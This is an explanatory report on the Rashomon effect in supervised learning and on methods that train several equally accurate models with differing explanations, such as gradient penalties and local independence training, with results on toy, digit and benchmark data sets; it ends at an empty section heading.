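# Training models to find several equally accurate explanations, and choosing among them without expert labels

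## What equally accurate explanations are

In supervised machine learning, developers start from examples with known answers, such as X-ray images with diagnoses or loan files with repayment records, and fit models, which are functions that turn a new input into a prediction. They test the models on examples kept out of the fitting and usually keep the one that scores best. But for many data sets, many models score nearly the same, and those models can base their predictions on different parts of the input. Developers who keep one of them also accept its explanation of which parts matter, without having a reason to prefer that explanation. This does little harm as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but it can do a lot when they no longer do, or when people wanted the model for its explanation.

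### Breiman's observation

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon Effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people testify about one violent incident, report the same facts and tell very different stories. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, explained it with linear regression. If an analyst wants the best equation that uses five of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 subsets to choose from, and usually many of them come within 1.0% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrated this with three equations. Only variable 8 appears in more than one of them, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

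Those equations are illustrations, but he also saw the effect in his own experiments. He trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data. With decision trees, removing a random 2–3% of the training examples could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error.

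Breiman criticized the habit of assuming one form of model, fitting it and drawing conclusions from its coefficients. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when many different models are equally good, an analyst cannot determine which one generated the data.

The effect also appears in credit data. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, fitted several kinds of model to 23 features of credit history to predict loan defaults. Logistic regression reached a test accuracy of 0.731, boosted decision trees 0.723 and a two-layer additive risk model 0.738. Accuracy varied by 0.02 to 0.03 across test folds, so the models were too close to rank with confidence. The researchers then used a measure from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, which scrambles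 one feature and calculates the factor by which the model's loss grows. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by 2%. Scrambling the measure of revolving debt raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but did not change the additive model's loss. An applicant who asked which features matter in a credit decision would therefore get a different answer depending on the model.

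### Rules, explanations and confounds

A model's *decision rule* is the mapping from inputs to predictions that it has learned. Nobody wrote this rule down, and nobody can read it directly from a neural network. An *explanation* describes which parts of the input, or which concepts, a prediction depends on and how. It is *faithful* if it describes the model correctly.

An explanation can describe a model faithfully even when the model is wrong about the world. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give the example of a model, first described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. Its developers wanted to use it to decide who should get care first. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk. That is a faithful explanation of the model's predictions, but acting on it would be dangerous because asthma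 makes pneumonia worse. Patients with asthma had done well in the records because hospitals had given them better care from the start, and a hospital that followed the model would have withdrawn that care. Asthma was a *confound*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change.

For models with smooth outputs, the *input gradient* is the cheapest explanation to compute. It lists the rates at which the output changes as each feature of a given input changes slightly:

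∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, …, ∂f/∂x_D)

A large entry in the gradient means that the output is sensitive to that feature at that input. At the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. Ross and colleagues call such explanations necessarily faithful because they come directly from the model's function, but concede that the gradients describe the model only near the input x and can vanish far from the boundary.

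Suppose a model outputs the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x₁)). Its slope in x₁ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at x₁ = 0 and about 0.00005 at x₁ = 10, although the model uses x₁ in the same way at both points. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal x₁, so their slope is 1 everywhere. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, take their gradients from the log-odds for a related reason, to keep tiny values from being rounded to zero in computer arithmetic.

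### Different models, not rival descriptions of one

Here, "several equally accurate explanations" usually means several models, each with a faithful explanation of itself. The phrase could also mean several descriptions that people give of one model.

A 2017 experiment by Ross and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. They combined two small data sets so that each example had four measurements of an iris flower and thirty from a breast-cancer sample, and both parts carried information about the label. Their network's average test accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set, so it clearly depended on them. LIME, a method that perturbs an input and fits a simple local model to the network's responses, nevertheless picked out only one important feature, from the cancer data. Input gradients pointed to the flower measurements. Both explanations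 describe the same network, so an experiment on that network is enough to show which is worse. But if one network read only the flower measurements, another read only the tumour measurements, and they scored equally, both explanations could be correct, and probing the networks would not settle which to use. Accounts of a single fixed network's inner workings can also compete, but that is a different problem.

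### The near-optimal set

"Equally accurate" needs a number. The *tolerance*, ε, is how much worse than the best model a candidate may score and still count. The *near-optimal set* collects everything within it:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the class of models being considered, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the loss of model f, in the simplest case its share of wrong predictions, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. If the best model errs on 5% of cases and the tolerance is 0.01, the set contains every model in F that errs on at most 6%. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) give the same formula in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, with a different letter for the tolerance. Most authors call the result the Rashomon set, and *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) lists "sets of good models" and "sets of competing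 models" as other names in use.

The set depends on the data, the model class and the loss, so a claim that "many good models exist" means little until its author has named all three. Definitions differ in other ways too:

- *The data behind the loss.* Semenova and colleagues compute it on training data. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, use held-out data, as does *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which points out the difference. For large networks held-out data is the safer choice, since such networks can fit a training set almost perfectly and still predict badly.
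- *The point of comparison.* Fisher and colleagues replace the best model with a reference model fixed in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) also starts from a reference model, one with satisfactory performance.
- *A fixed bar.* Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, admit every model whose loss is at most ε, with no best model in the formula. If the best model is perfect, this comes to the same thing.

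No theory determines the right tolerance. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* leaves the choice to the application, and Apicella and colleagues ran their analysis at ten values between 0.001 and 0.03. No one can list every near-optimal neural network either, so researchers train a pool of networks (Apicella and colleagues trained 100 per setting) and keep those within the tolerance of the best one in the pool. The pool will not include rules that ordinary training never finds, however accurate they are.

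The size of the set is also a poor guide to how much its members differ. Apicella and colleagues separately measured how many near-optimal models there are, how often they predict different labels for the same input, and how far they rely on different features when they predict the same label. Varying the random starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal models, but more disagreement among them, than varying the order of the training data. They compared the models' use of features with maps that assign each feature a relevance score, and they warn that differences between these maps are evidence of different grounds for a prediction but do not prove that the internal mechanisms differ.

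### An example with two features

A small example that goes back to Ross and colleagues in 2018 illustrates most of the difficulty and can be checked by hand. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂. In every training point the two features have the same sign, and the label is that sign. Rule A uses the sign of x₁ as its prediction, rule B the sign of x₂, and rule C the sign of their sum. All three rules score 100% on the training set and on held-out points from the same source.

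| | Score | Input gradient | Label at (3, −1) | Label at (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | x₁ | (1, 0) | + | + |
| Rule B | x₂ | (0, 1) | − | − |
| Rule C | (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | (1, 1)/√2 | + | − |

Dividing rule C by √2 gives its gradient a length of 1 without changing its predictions. The gradients of A and B are at right angles, and C's is at 45 degrees to both. A and B disagree on every input whose features have opposite signs, and there C predicts the sign of whichever feature is larger in absolute value. If inputs are spread evenly over a square centered on the origin, A and B disagree on half of it, and C disagrees with each of them on a quarter. In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) built several data sets with gaps of this kind, where two classifiers can agree on all the training data and disagree everywhere in the gaps.

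Any rule that predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ makes no training errors as long as neither weight is negative and at least one is positive. Among linear rules, the near-optimal set at tolerance zero therefore includes a quarter-circle of directions, with A and B at its ends and C in the middle. A positive tolerance widens this set only slightly. If the training points fill the two same-sign quarters of the square evenly, a rule with w₂ = −t·w₁ for a small positive t errs on a share t/2 of them. A tolerance of 0.01 then allows t up to 0.02, which is about 1.1 degrees beyond rule A and, by symmetry, the same amount beyond rule B. Nearly all the ambiguity comes from the lack of training points in the other two quarters rather than from the tolerance.

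Ordinary training does not produce models across this whole range. When Ross and colleagues trained a network in the usual way on such data, it learned a dense combination of both features, much like rule C. Finding A and B requires training several models, either one after another, with each pushed to differ from the earlier ones, or together, so that they respond to different changes in the input.

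Lee and colleagues imagine a training set in which the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. If x₁ is the animal and x₂ is the background, rule B gets a perfect score on this set by detecting the background. The training photographs don't show that the background is the confound. It becomes one when the model has to classify a photograph of a cow in the desert. If the task were to recognise terrain, the animal would be the confound instead.

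### Three things called labels

People use "label" for three kinds of information, so the claim that a method works "without labels" is of little use until readers know which kind the method does not need.

*Outcome labels* are the answers in the data set: cow or camel, default or repayment. Every training method discussed here needs them.

*Expert marks*, the "expert labels" in this report's title, are annotations showing which features should matter. Ross and colleagues (2017) store them in a matrix A with one row per example and one column per feature, where A_nd = 1 means that feature d should be irrelevant to example n. Training then penalises large input gradients at the marked places. In the two-feature example, someone who knows that the background is irrelevant would fill the second column with ones, and the penalty would push training towards rule A. Marking examples takes work.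 On a toy image data set with two valid rules, switching the network from one rule to the other required marks on about 1,000 examples, 5% of the data, though 50 were enough when every training batch included marked ones.

*Subgroup labels* record which part of the population an example comes from, such as whether a photographed waterbird has water or land behind it. They don't specify which feature a model should use, but they come close, because someone had to suspect that the background mattered before recording it. Group DRO, a method that trains for the worst result over predefined subgroups, needs these labels during training. Other methods use them only to tune their settings. Lee and colleagues cite one such method, JTT, whose accuracy on the worst subgroup of a bird benchmark was 86.7% when tuned on subgroup labels and 62.5% when tuned on average accuracy. Their own method, DivDis,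 scored 85.6% and 81.0%. On a benchmark of celebrity faces, DivDis scored 55.0% either way, far below the 81.1% that JTT reached with subgroup labels, so doing without the labels can mean lower accuracy.

Methods that produce candidate explanations without expert labels differ in the other data they use. The gradient-based training of Ross and colleagues (2019) uses only outcome labels. DivDis also uses unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, then a few outcome labels from those conditions, 16 in most of the experiments, to choose one candidate. D-BAT, introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), also trains on unlabelled inputs from other conditions. It needs some labelled data from the new task if the user wants a single model instead of an average over all of them.

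Experts can also contribute after training. In 2017 Ross and colleagues generated alternative models without any marked examples and proposed that a domain expert inspect them and choose. Lee and colleagues offer a similar option, in which a person compares heat maps of the image regions each model uses with the features known to be relevant. Both options still rely on expert knowledge, but they take less work because the expert judges a handful of models instead of marking a thousand examples.

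## Training alternatives one after another

Retraining a network from new random weights may not yield a second explanation, because the network can learn the same rule every time. This happened to Ross and colleagues in 2017 on a toy image data set they had built to support two equally good rules, so they changed the training objective instead. Their method, *find-another-explanation*, penalizes each new network for being sensitive to the features that mattered most to the networks before it. The penalty is the one they had designed for expert marks, except that the marks now come from the earlier networks' gradients.

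### The loss function

With A as the matrix of marks from the previous section, training looks for the network weights θ that minimise

L(θ, X, y, A) = − Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network assigns to that class.

The first part, labeled "right answers", is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct classes high probabilities. The middle part, "right reasons", squares the marked entries of the input gradient and adds them up. Unmarked entries add nothing, so the network can depend on those features without penalty. The last part discourages large weights, as in most neural network training. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily these two penalties count.

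The middle part uses the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over all classes. With two classes, the sum is log p + log(1 − p), and its slope is (1 − 2p) times the slope of the log-odds. In the earlier example, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−x₁)), the slope of p is almost zero at x₁ = 10, but the slope of the sum is about −1. The penalty therefore still applies where the network is confident, although it is zero at p = 0.5. In their conference slides, Ross and colleagues interpret the sum as a distance from total uncertainty. On that reading, the penalty limits how much a marked feature can change the network's confidence.

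The method penalizes large gradients at marked features rather than rewarding them at relevant ones, because a good model's gradients should be small far from the decision boundary anyway, and nobody knows in advance how large the relevant ones should be. It also uses a penalty instead of deleting the marked features, since even an expert's marks can be imprecise. This caution matters more when the marks come from a computation, which has no information about which features are misleading.

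### The search

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network with every entry of A at zero, so that the middle part of the loss disappears.
2. Compute this network's input gradient at every training example.
3. Find the largest component of each gradient, ignoring signs, and set A_nd = 1 for every component that is at least a fraction c of it.
4. Train a new network with this A.
5. Mark the new network's large components in the same way, add them to the existing marks, and train again.

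Step 5 takes the union of the old and new marks. Otherwise the third network could return to the first network's rule without penalty.

In most experiments Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000, and they often set c to 0.67, which tended to mark 2–5% of the gradient components. The number of marked components fell roughly exponentially as c rose. In images, if one pixel's component is much larger than its neighbours', the cutoff marks only that pixel. The next network can then use the same part of the image through the neighbouring pixels, so a new mask may not produce a new rule.

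Explanations must be quick to compute because the search requires explaining the whole training set after each round, and the penalty requires gradients throughout training. In the paper's laptop tests on 784-pixel digit images, each input gradient took 0.000045 seconds and each LIME explanation took 1.54 seconds. At those speeds, one pass over 60,000 images would take about three seconds with gradients and more than a day with LIME.

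They stop when accuracy falls, when the explanations no longer change, or when the explanations change only after a large increase in λ₁. In the 2017 paper, they concluded that the search has then covered the space of possible models. In his master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), Ross weakened this to "may have spanned" and added a footnote about simple cases in which the search misses models. The weaker wording is right, because a failed round shows only that training did not find another accurate network under those marks and that penalty.

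The paper leaves the final choice to a domain expert. It also suggests that experts first label or review the examples on which the networks disagree, and that the number of networks found roughly measures how redundant the data set is.

### Setting the penalty weight

Developers usually choose a constant such as λ₁ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out examples. This fails when the held-out examples contain the same confound as the training examples. A network that exploits the confound then scores well on both, so any penalty that stops it from doing so appears to make the network worse. Cross-validation would tend to select a λ₁ close to zero, which switches the method off.

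Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" parts of the loss have roughly equal magnitudes at the start of training. With ten classes, a network that guesses uniformly has a cross-entropy of about 2.3 per image, so a weight of 1,000 balances the loss if the squared gradients at marked pixels add up to about 0.002 per image. In their test, missing this balance by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy. With a far larger λ₁, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than random guessing.

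The rule's main advantage is that it needs no unconfounded data. But it is a heuristic, and the evidence given for it is a plot in which the balanced region coincides with the highest test accuracy. The balance can also shift during a search, because the marks accumulate and the same λ₁ multiplies a longer sum.

### The search on two features

The two-feature data set from the previous section shows when the search works. Rule A uses x₁, rule B uses x₂ and rule C uses their sum. If each network's log-odds are w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient points in the same direction at every input, so every row of the mask is the same.

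Let the first network's gradient be (1, 0.3). The second component is 0.3 times the first, below the cutoff of 0.67, so only x₁ is marked. Training then penalizes the next network for any weight on x₁ but not on x₂. Since x₂ alone predicts every training label, this network learns rule B, with a gradient of (0, 1). The combined marks now cover both features, leaving no unmarked feature for another network to use.

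This search finds rule B but only approximates rule A. The first network still uses x₂ a little. At the input (1, −4), its score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it predicts a minus where rule A predicts a plus. The procedure never goes back to remove this dependence from the first network. An analyst who wanted rule A would have to train once more with marks on x₂ only.

Now suppose the first network learns rule C, whose gradient is (1, 1). Both components equal the maximum, so the method marks both features at any cutoff. The next network is then penalized equally for sensitivity to either feature, and rule C gives the lowest penalty. Weights of (1, 0) and (½, ½) give the same score to any point with x₁ = x₂, but their squares add up to 1 and ½, respectively. The search therefore stops after one round with a single candidate, although rules A and B both fit the data perfectly.

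The search can fail without an exact tie. With c = 0.67, the first mask covers both features whenever the smaller weight is at least 0.67 times the larger. This happens for directions between about 34 and 56 degrees, which make up a quarter of all the linear rules that fit the data. The networks that Ross trained from several random starts usually ended up in this range. In a 2018 workshop paper, Ross and colleagues confirmed that the search fails even on their simplest two-feature data set, and proposed training all the models jointly to fix this.

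The search therefore depends on the first network using only some of the available signals. This is a drawback, because analysts would particularly like to separate the signals in a network that has blended all of them.

### Results with masks supplied by the researchers

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on four data sets, always with a small network that had two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. For three of the data sets, they also supplied masks themselves. Those experiments test whether the penalty can change a network's rule when someone already knows what to penalise.

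*Toy Color* consists of images of 5 × 5 pixels in four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither condition holds. A network can therefore classify every image correctly using either the corners or the top row. The network learned the corner rule by default, but switched to the top-row rule when the researchers marked the corners. With weaker penalties or fewer marked examples, it learned a hybrid of the two rules over a wide range of settings. Marking pixels also reduced the amount of data needed. When the researchers marked every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 when they marked nothing.

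*Iris-Cancer* is the combination of flower and tumour measurements described earlier. Test accuracy on it fell from 92% to 81% without the four iris features. When the researchers marked those features during training, the network scored almost the same with and without them.

*Decoy MNIST* adds a confound to a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each training image has a gray 4 × 4 swatch in a randomly chosen corner, and its shade is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 3 always comes with shade 180. The shades are random in the test images. The network scored 98% in training and 96% on the test with the original digits, but 99.6% and 55% with the swatches. After the researchers marked the swatches, test accuracy returned to the level of the original digits. A needs a separate row for each example here because the swatch moves from corner to corner.

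### Results of the search without supplied masks

On Toy Color, the search found both rules. The first network used the corners, and the second, trained with λ₁ = 1,000, used the top row. The researchers raised λ₁ to 1,000,000 for the third network, whose explanations were noisy and whose accuracy was no better than guessing. They acknowledge that this accuracy may be misleading, since a penalty that large can outweigh the cross-entropy by itself, so they rely instead on the explanations having stopped changing.

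The search succeeds on Toy Color partly because of the data. The four corners can share a colour in only 4 ways, but the three top-row pixels can have three different colours in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. Ross suggests that the top-row rule may therefore be harder to learn. The first network learned only the easier corner rule, which left the top-row rule for a later network to find, as the search requires.

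On Iris-Cancer, Ross and colleagues found that the first network relied heavily on the iris features and had high training accuracy but low test accuracy. Later networks had smaller gradients on those features, lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy. Nobody had indicated that the iris features were misleading, but they were misleading only because the researchers removed them at test time. If the researchers had removed the tumour measurements instead, the first network would have been the better choice.

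On Decoy MNIST, one penalised round was enough to recover the accuracy of the original digits, partly because a swatch covers only 16 of 784 pixels, about 2%, so the marks from a single round can cover it. In later rounds, the gradients spread more evenly and often lay along the strokes of the digits. In their slides, Ross and colleagues report that accuracy fell very slowly over the rounds, which they attribute to redundancy in the images. By the last round, however, some networks had begun to use the swatches again, probably because the accumulated marks covered so much of each image that using the swatches incurred no more penalty than using other pixels. Setting λ₁ too high also made the results erratic.

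So later networks are not necessarily better, and the order of the rounds does not show where to stop. The researchers could recognise the good round because they had test images with random swatches, which a user with only one confounded data set would lack.

Decoy MNIST also shows that when a confound improves accuracy, the tolerance can exclude the correct rule. A network that ignored the swatches would presumably score about 98% in training, like the network trained on the original digits. This is 1.6 percentage points below the network that used the swatches. If an analyst judged candidates on confounded images like these and allowed a tolerance of 0.01, or one percentage point, the network with the correct rule would fall outside the near-optimal set. The 2017 experiments did not fix a tolerance in advance.

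The fourth data set, from *20 Newsgroups*, contains posts from two forums, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The researchers represented each post by weighted counts of 5,000 terms and did not plant a confound or supply a mask. Their first network was 94% accurate. In one example, its gradients linked "church" with Christianity, which makes sense, but also "13" with Christianity and "edu" with atheism, which are probably quirks of the collection. The most important words changed from round to round and mostly remained plausible. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

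The paper reports that accuracy stayed high on all these data sets while the decision boundaries shifted. On the newsgroups data, accuracy stayed high only in training. A network that fits the training posts in a different way but loses test accuracy does not count as an equally accurate explanation. Of the four data sets, this one is the most like an ordinary problem with no planted answer, and it gives the weakest support for the method.

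### What later work changed

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) later questioned the penalty itself in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. Because gradients are local, a function can be flat in x₂ at every training example and still change with x₂ between them. They demonstrated this with a small network on two-feature data. The gradient penalty made the boundary independent of the irrelevant feature at the training points, but the boundary still curved with that feature overall. The curve disappeared only when they added a strong penalty on the network's weights, which smooths the whole function and can reduce accuracy. They also proved a version of the result for Gaussian processes, a family of models whose smoothness is set explicitly.

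Their alternative, robust training, changes the marked features within a set range during training and requires the prediction to stay correct. They compared the two approaches on a harder Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy sits beside the digit and the two swap places at random. All the methods below except ordinary training used supplied masks. Worst-digit accuracy is the accuracy on whichever digit a network classified worst.

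| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Robust training (worst change found by search) | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| Both combined | 96.9% | 95.8% |

The gradients explain why the combination helps. Under the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was only about 0.002, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit, because the penalty had flattened the network's response to everything. A second form of robust training, which calculates guaranteed bounds on the output, lowered the ratio to 5%, even though the decoy gradient itself was much larger, at 6.7. A small gradient at the marked features is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped using them.

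This also applies to find-another-explanation, which uses the same penalty with less reliable masks. But Heo and colleagues did not test a search that computes its own masks, and they tuned their settings on validation images with altered decoys, which such a search would not have. Their figures therefore show how much a better penalty can achieve under favourable conditions.

Another line of work hides the features the first network relies on most instead of penalising them. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) trains an image classifier to completion, computes a heat map of the regions behind each prediction, and blacks out every location whose heat-map value is more than two standard deviations above the image's mean. It then trains the same network on the blacked-out images for one more epoch, a single pass through the data. More epochs or a high learning rate made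 the network forget what it had learned before. The method requires no expert marks or subgroup labels, but it hides the features whether or not they are misleading.

On the CelebA benchmark of celebrity faces, where hair colour correlates with gender, MaskTune raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 47.2% to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. The gain was smaller on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds on land and water backgrounds, where worst-subgroup accuracy rose from 80.8% to 86.4%. Before that test, the researchers corrected wrong labels and removed images that showed both kinds of bird. Those corrections alone raised the ordinary network's accuracy on the worst subgroup from a published 60% to 80.8%, much more than MaskTune added. The researchers also note that MaskTune may miss a confound that faintly shifts all the pixel values of some images, as a particular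 camera might, because there is no specific region to black out.

MaskTune usually produces one network that draws on more features, whereas find-another-explanation produces a set to choose from. In a variant that combines the two aims, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues keep the networks from before and after the extra epoch, multiply their probabilities, and decline to predict when the product is low. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, declining about 10% of the images cut the error rate from 9.0% to 4.7%. This lets a user benefit from two explanations without deciding which is right, but it leaves some cases unanswered.

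*Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) still uses the sequential idea. It searches for accurate neural models whose interpretations differ as much as possible from those of existing models. On METABRIC, a breast-cancer data set, it found three models that shared no important genes with the models from ten ordinary training runs. Agreement among ten runs can therefore give false confidence in a list of genes.

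The same work builds on the old remark about redundancy and proposes measuring it by adding models one at a time and recording how fast performance declines. A faster decline would suggest that the data allow fewer alternatives. The proposal is untested, and correlated features could distort the measurement. If two genes rise and fall together, a search can swap one for the other and produce an apparently new interpretation with almost no loss of accuracy, even when both genes reflect the same biological process.

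## Training models together to react to different input changes

Training all the models at once removes the sequential search's dependence on the first network it trains. Ross and colleagues do this with *local independence training*, which penalizes any two models whose outputs respond to the same small changes in the input.

### Independent, complete and maximal sets

The definitions start from a set of classifiers that all have a training accuracy above 1 − ε. The set is *independent* if, for inputs spread evenly over the whole input space, the output of one classifier carries no information about the output of any other:

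p(f_i(x), f_j(x)) = p(f_i(x)) · p(f_j(x))

This condition depends on the shape of the input space. In the two-feature example, rule A uses x₁ and rule B uses x₂. On a square with sides along the axes, knowing x₁ does not help predict x₂, so A and B are independent. On a disk, x₂ must be close to zero when x₁ is near its minimum or maximum, so the same two rules are not independent.

Ross and colleagues therefore use a local version of independence. Two classifiers are *locally independent* at x if their outputs are independent under a tiny random change to x that is equally likely in every direction. They are called locally independent, without reference to a point, if this holds everywhere in the input space. A set is *complete* if no other sufficiently accurate classifier is locally independent of all its members. A *maximal set* is a largest possible set that is both locally independent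 and complete.

The size requirement is needed because rule C, which uses the sum of the two features, forms a complete set by itself. A classifier that is locally independent of C can respond only to the difference x₁ − x₂. This difference is 2 at both (3, 1), which is labeled plus, and (−1, −3), which is labeled minus. If the training points fill both quarters evenly, no such classifier can beat chance. But A and B also form a complete set, and it is larger, so C alone is not maximal and the definition favors the two separate rules over the combined one.

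### From tiny changes to perpendicular gradients

Nobody can test independence at every point directly, but for very small changes it reduces to a simple condition on the input gradients. Let δ be a normally distributed random change with mean zero and the same small variance σ² in every direction. Near x each classifier is almost linear, so its output changes by

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ δ · ∇f(x)

For two classifiers f and g, these changes are jointly normal, because both are weighted sums of the same normal variables. Their covariance is σ² ∇f(x) · ∇g(x), and their standard deviations are σ|∇f(x)| and σ|∇g(x)|. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations cancels σ and leaves the correlation:

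corr = ∇f(x) · ∇g(x) / ( |∇f(x)| |∇g(x)| ) = cos(∇f(x), ∇g(x))

Jointly normal variables are independent exactly when their correlation is zero. So f and g are locally independent at x when their input gradients are perpendicular there, provided neither gradient is zero. The mutual information, which measures how much one change reveals about the other, is

I = −½ ln( 1 − cos²(∇f(x), ∇g(x)) )

Rules A and B have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the squared cosine between them and the mutual information are both 0. For A and C, the squared cosine is 0.5, so the mutual information is −½ ln 0.5, or about 0.35 nats (half a bit).

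Ross and colleagues (2019) derive the same condition geometrically. They move the input in the direction that raises g fastest and require f to stay the same. For rule B, that direction is (0, 1). A step in that direction leaves rule A's score unchanged but raises rule C's.

### The loss function

Training then minimizes one loss over the weights θ₁, …, θ_M of all M models:

Σ_m L(θ_m) + λ Σ_{a<b} E[ cos²( ∇f_a(x), ∇f_b(x) ) ]

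The first part of the loss is each model's ordinary cross-entropy. The second averages the squared cosine over the training inputs and sums it over all pairs of models. Ross and colleagues add 10⁻⁶ to the denominator of the cosine to avoid division by zero, and advise setting λ by the same initial balance as in the sequential search. They used λ = 0.1 in all their 2018 experiments.

On the two-feature data, A and B are the pair of linear rules that minimizes the loss. The accurate rules span a quarter-circle of directions, and only A and B, at its two ends, are 90 degrees apart. If both networks start close to rule C, they still differ slightly because their random starting weights differ, and the penalty then pushes them apart until they reach A and B.

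The answer is this definite only because the training points fill both quarters. If they all lay within 30 degrees of the diagonal, the accurate rules would span 120 degrees, and many perpendicular pairs would fit. Training would return one of these pairs, not necessarily A and B.

### Recovering known rules

Ross and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on data with known answers. In the first tests, they drew training points from the parts of a plane where two functions have the same sign. They used three pairs of functions: x and y, the same pair rotated by 60 degrees, and the curved pair 2xy and x² − y². Ordinary networks learned a mix of both functions in each pair. Two networks trained together recovered the two functions fairly well, even outside the training region. Selecting features could have separated only the first pair, because every function in the other pairs depends on both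 x and y.

A larger test had eight features and four functions, each using its own two features. All four functions gave the same labels on the training data. The researchers measured accuracy against each function separately. Logistic regression scored 99% in training but 49% to 75% on the four tests, and a decision tree scored 100% in training but 54% to 77% on the tests. Models usually considered interpretable therefore also blended the functions. Four networks trained together closely matched the four functions, but the researchers knew in advance how many functions to look for and that each could classify the training data perfectly.

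The 2019 paper compared the method with *negative correlation learning*, an older technique that rewards models for differing in their predictions on the training data. With a low weight on diversity, the older technique produced two identical decision boundaries. With a weight of 2 or more, one of the models fell to random guessing. A careful search between 1 and 2 found a weight that produced variety, but only by moving the boundaries into the training data. Two accurate models have to agree on the training labels, so pushing their predictions apart there reduces accuracy. Their gradients can differ without reducing accuracy, and Ross and colleagues got diverse models over several orders of magnitude of λ.

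### Perpendicular gradients without different rules

Models can also satisfy the penalty without differing in any useful way. Suppose the two-feature example has a third feature, x₃, that is zero in every input. The scores x₁ + x₂ + √2·x₃ and x₁ + x₂ − √2·x₃ have the gradients (1, 1, √2) and (1, 1, −√2). These gradients are perpendicular, since their dot product is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, but both models give the same output as rule C on every input.

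Images often contain such features, for example border pixels that are always black. When Ross and colleagues applied the penalty to networks that classified handwritten digits, the networks developed very large gradients at pixels that never change, which satisfied the penalty without reducing accuracy. Ross and colleagues also describe a failure in which each model uses different pixels. If one network uses the odd pixels and another uses the even ones, their gradients are perpendicular, but the two networks can still follow the same rule because neighboring pixels carry much the same information.

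Both failures arise because the penalty covers changes in every direction of pixel space, while real images vary in far fewer directions. Both proposed remedies restrict the comparison to the *data manifold*, the set of realistic inputs.

One remedy is to compress the inputs first. Ross and colleagues did this with dSprites, 64 × 64 images of simple shapes that vary in type, scale, rotation and position. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them, and then trained the classifiers on those numbers. In the labeled images, scale, horizontal position and vertical position were either all above their medians or all below, so any one of the three predicted the label. An ordinary classifier combined them, while three classifiers trained together separated horizontal from vertical position almost perfectly.

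Training a network to use scale alone was harder because the autoencoder had partly mixed scale with position. The network that came closest made errors on the training data, so a strict limit on training error would exclude it. The autoencoder was also trained on the full collection, which includes images where scale and position imply different labels. Developers who have only the labeled, confounded images could not train the same autoencoder.

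The other remedy, from the 2019 paper, keeps the original inputs but projects each gradient onto the directions in which the data vary. In the example with x₃, those directions are x₁ and x₂. Both gradients become (1, 1), the squared cosine rises from 0 to 1, and the penalty applies in full. Projection also works when two pixels always have the same value, because the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) project onto the same line. In a synthetic test, Ross and colleagues placed two-dimensional data on a curved surface in three dimensions. The plain penalty barely separated the two models, while the projected penalty made their boundaries on the surface as different as possible. Ross and colleagues knew the exact surface in this test, but with real data an analyst has to estimate it.

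### Benchmarks and intensive-care records

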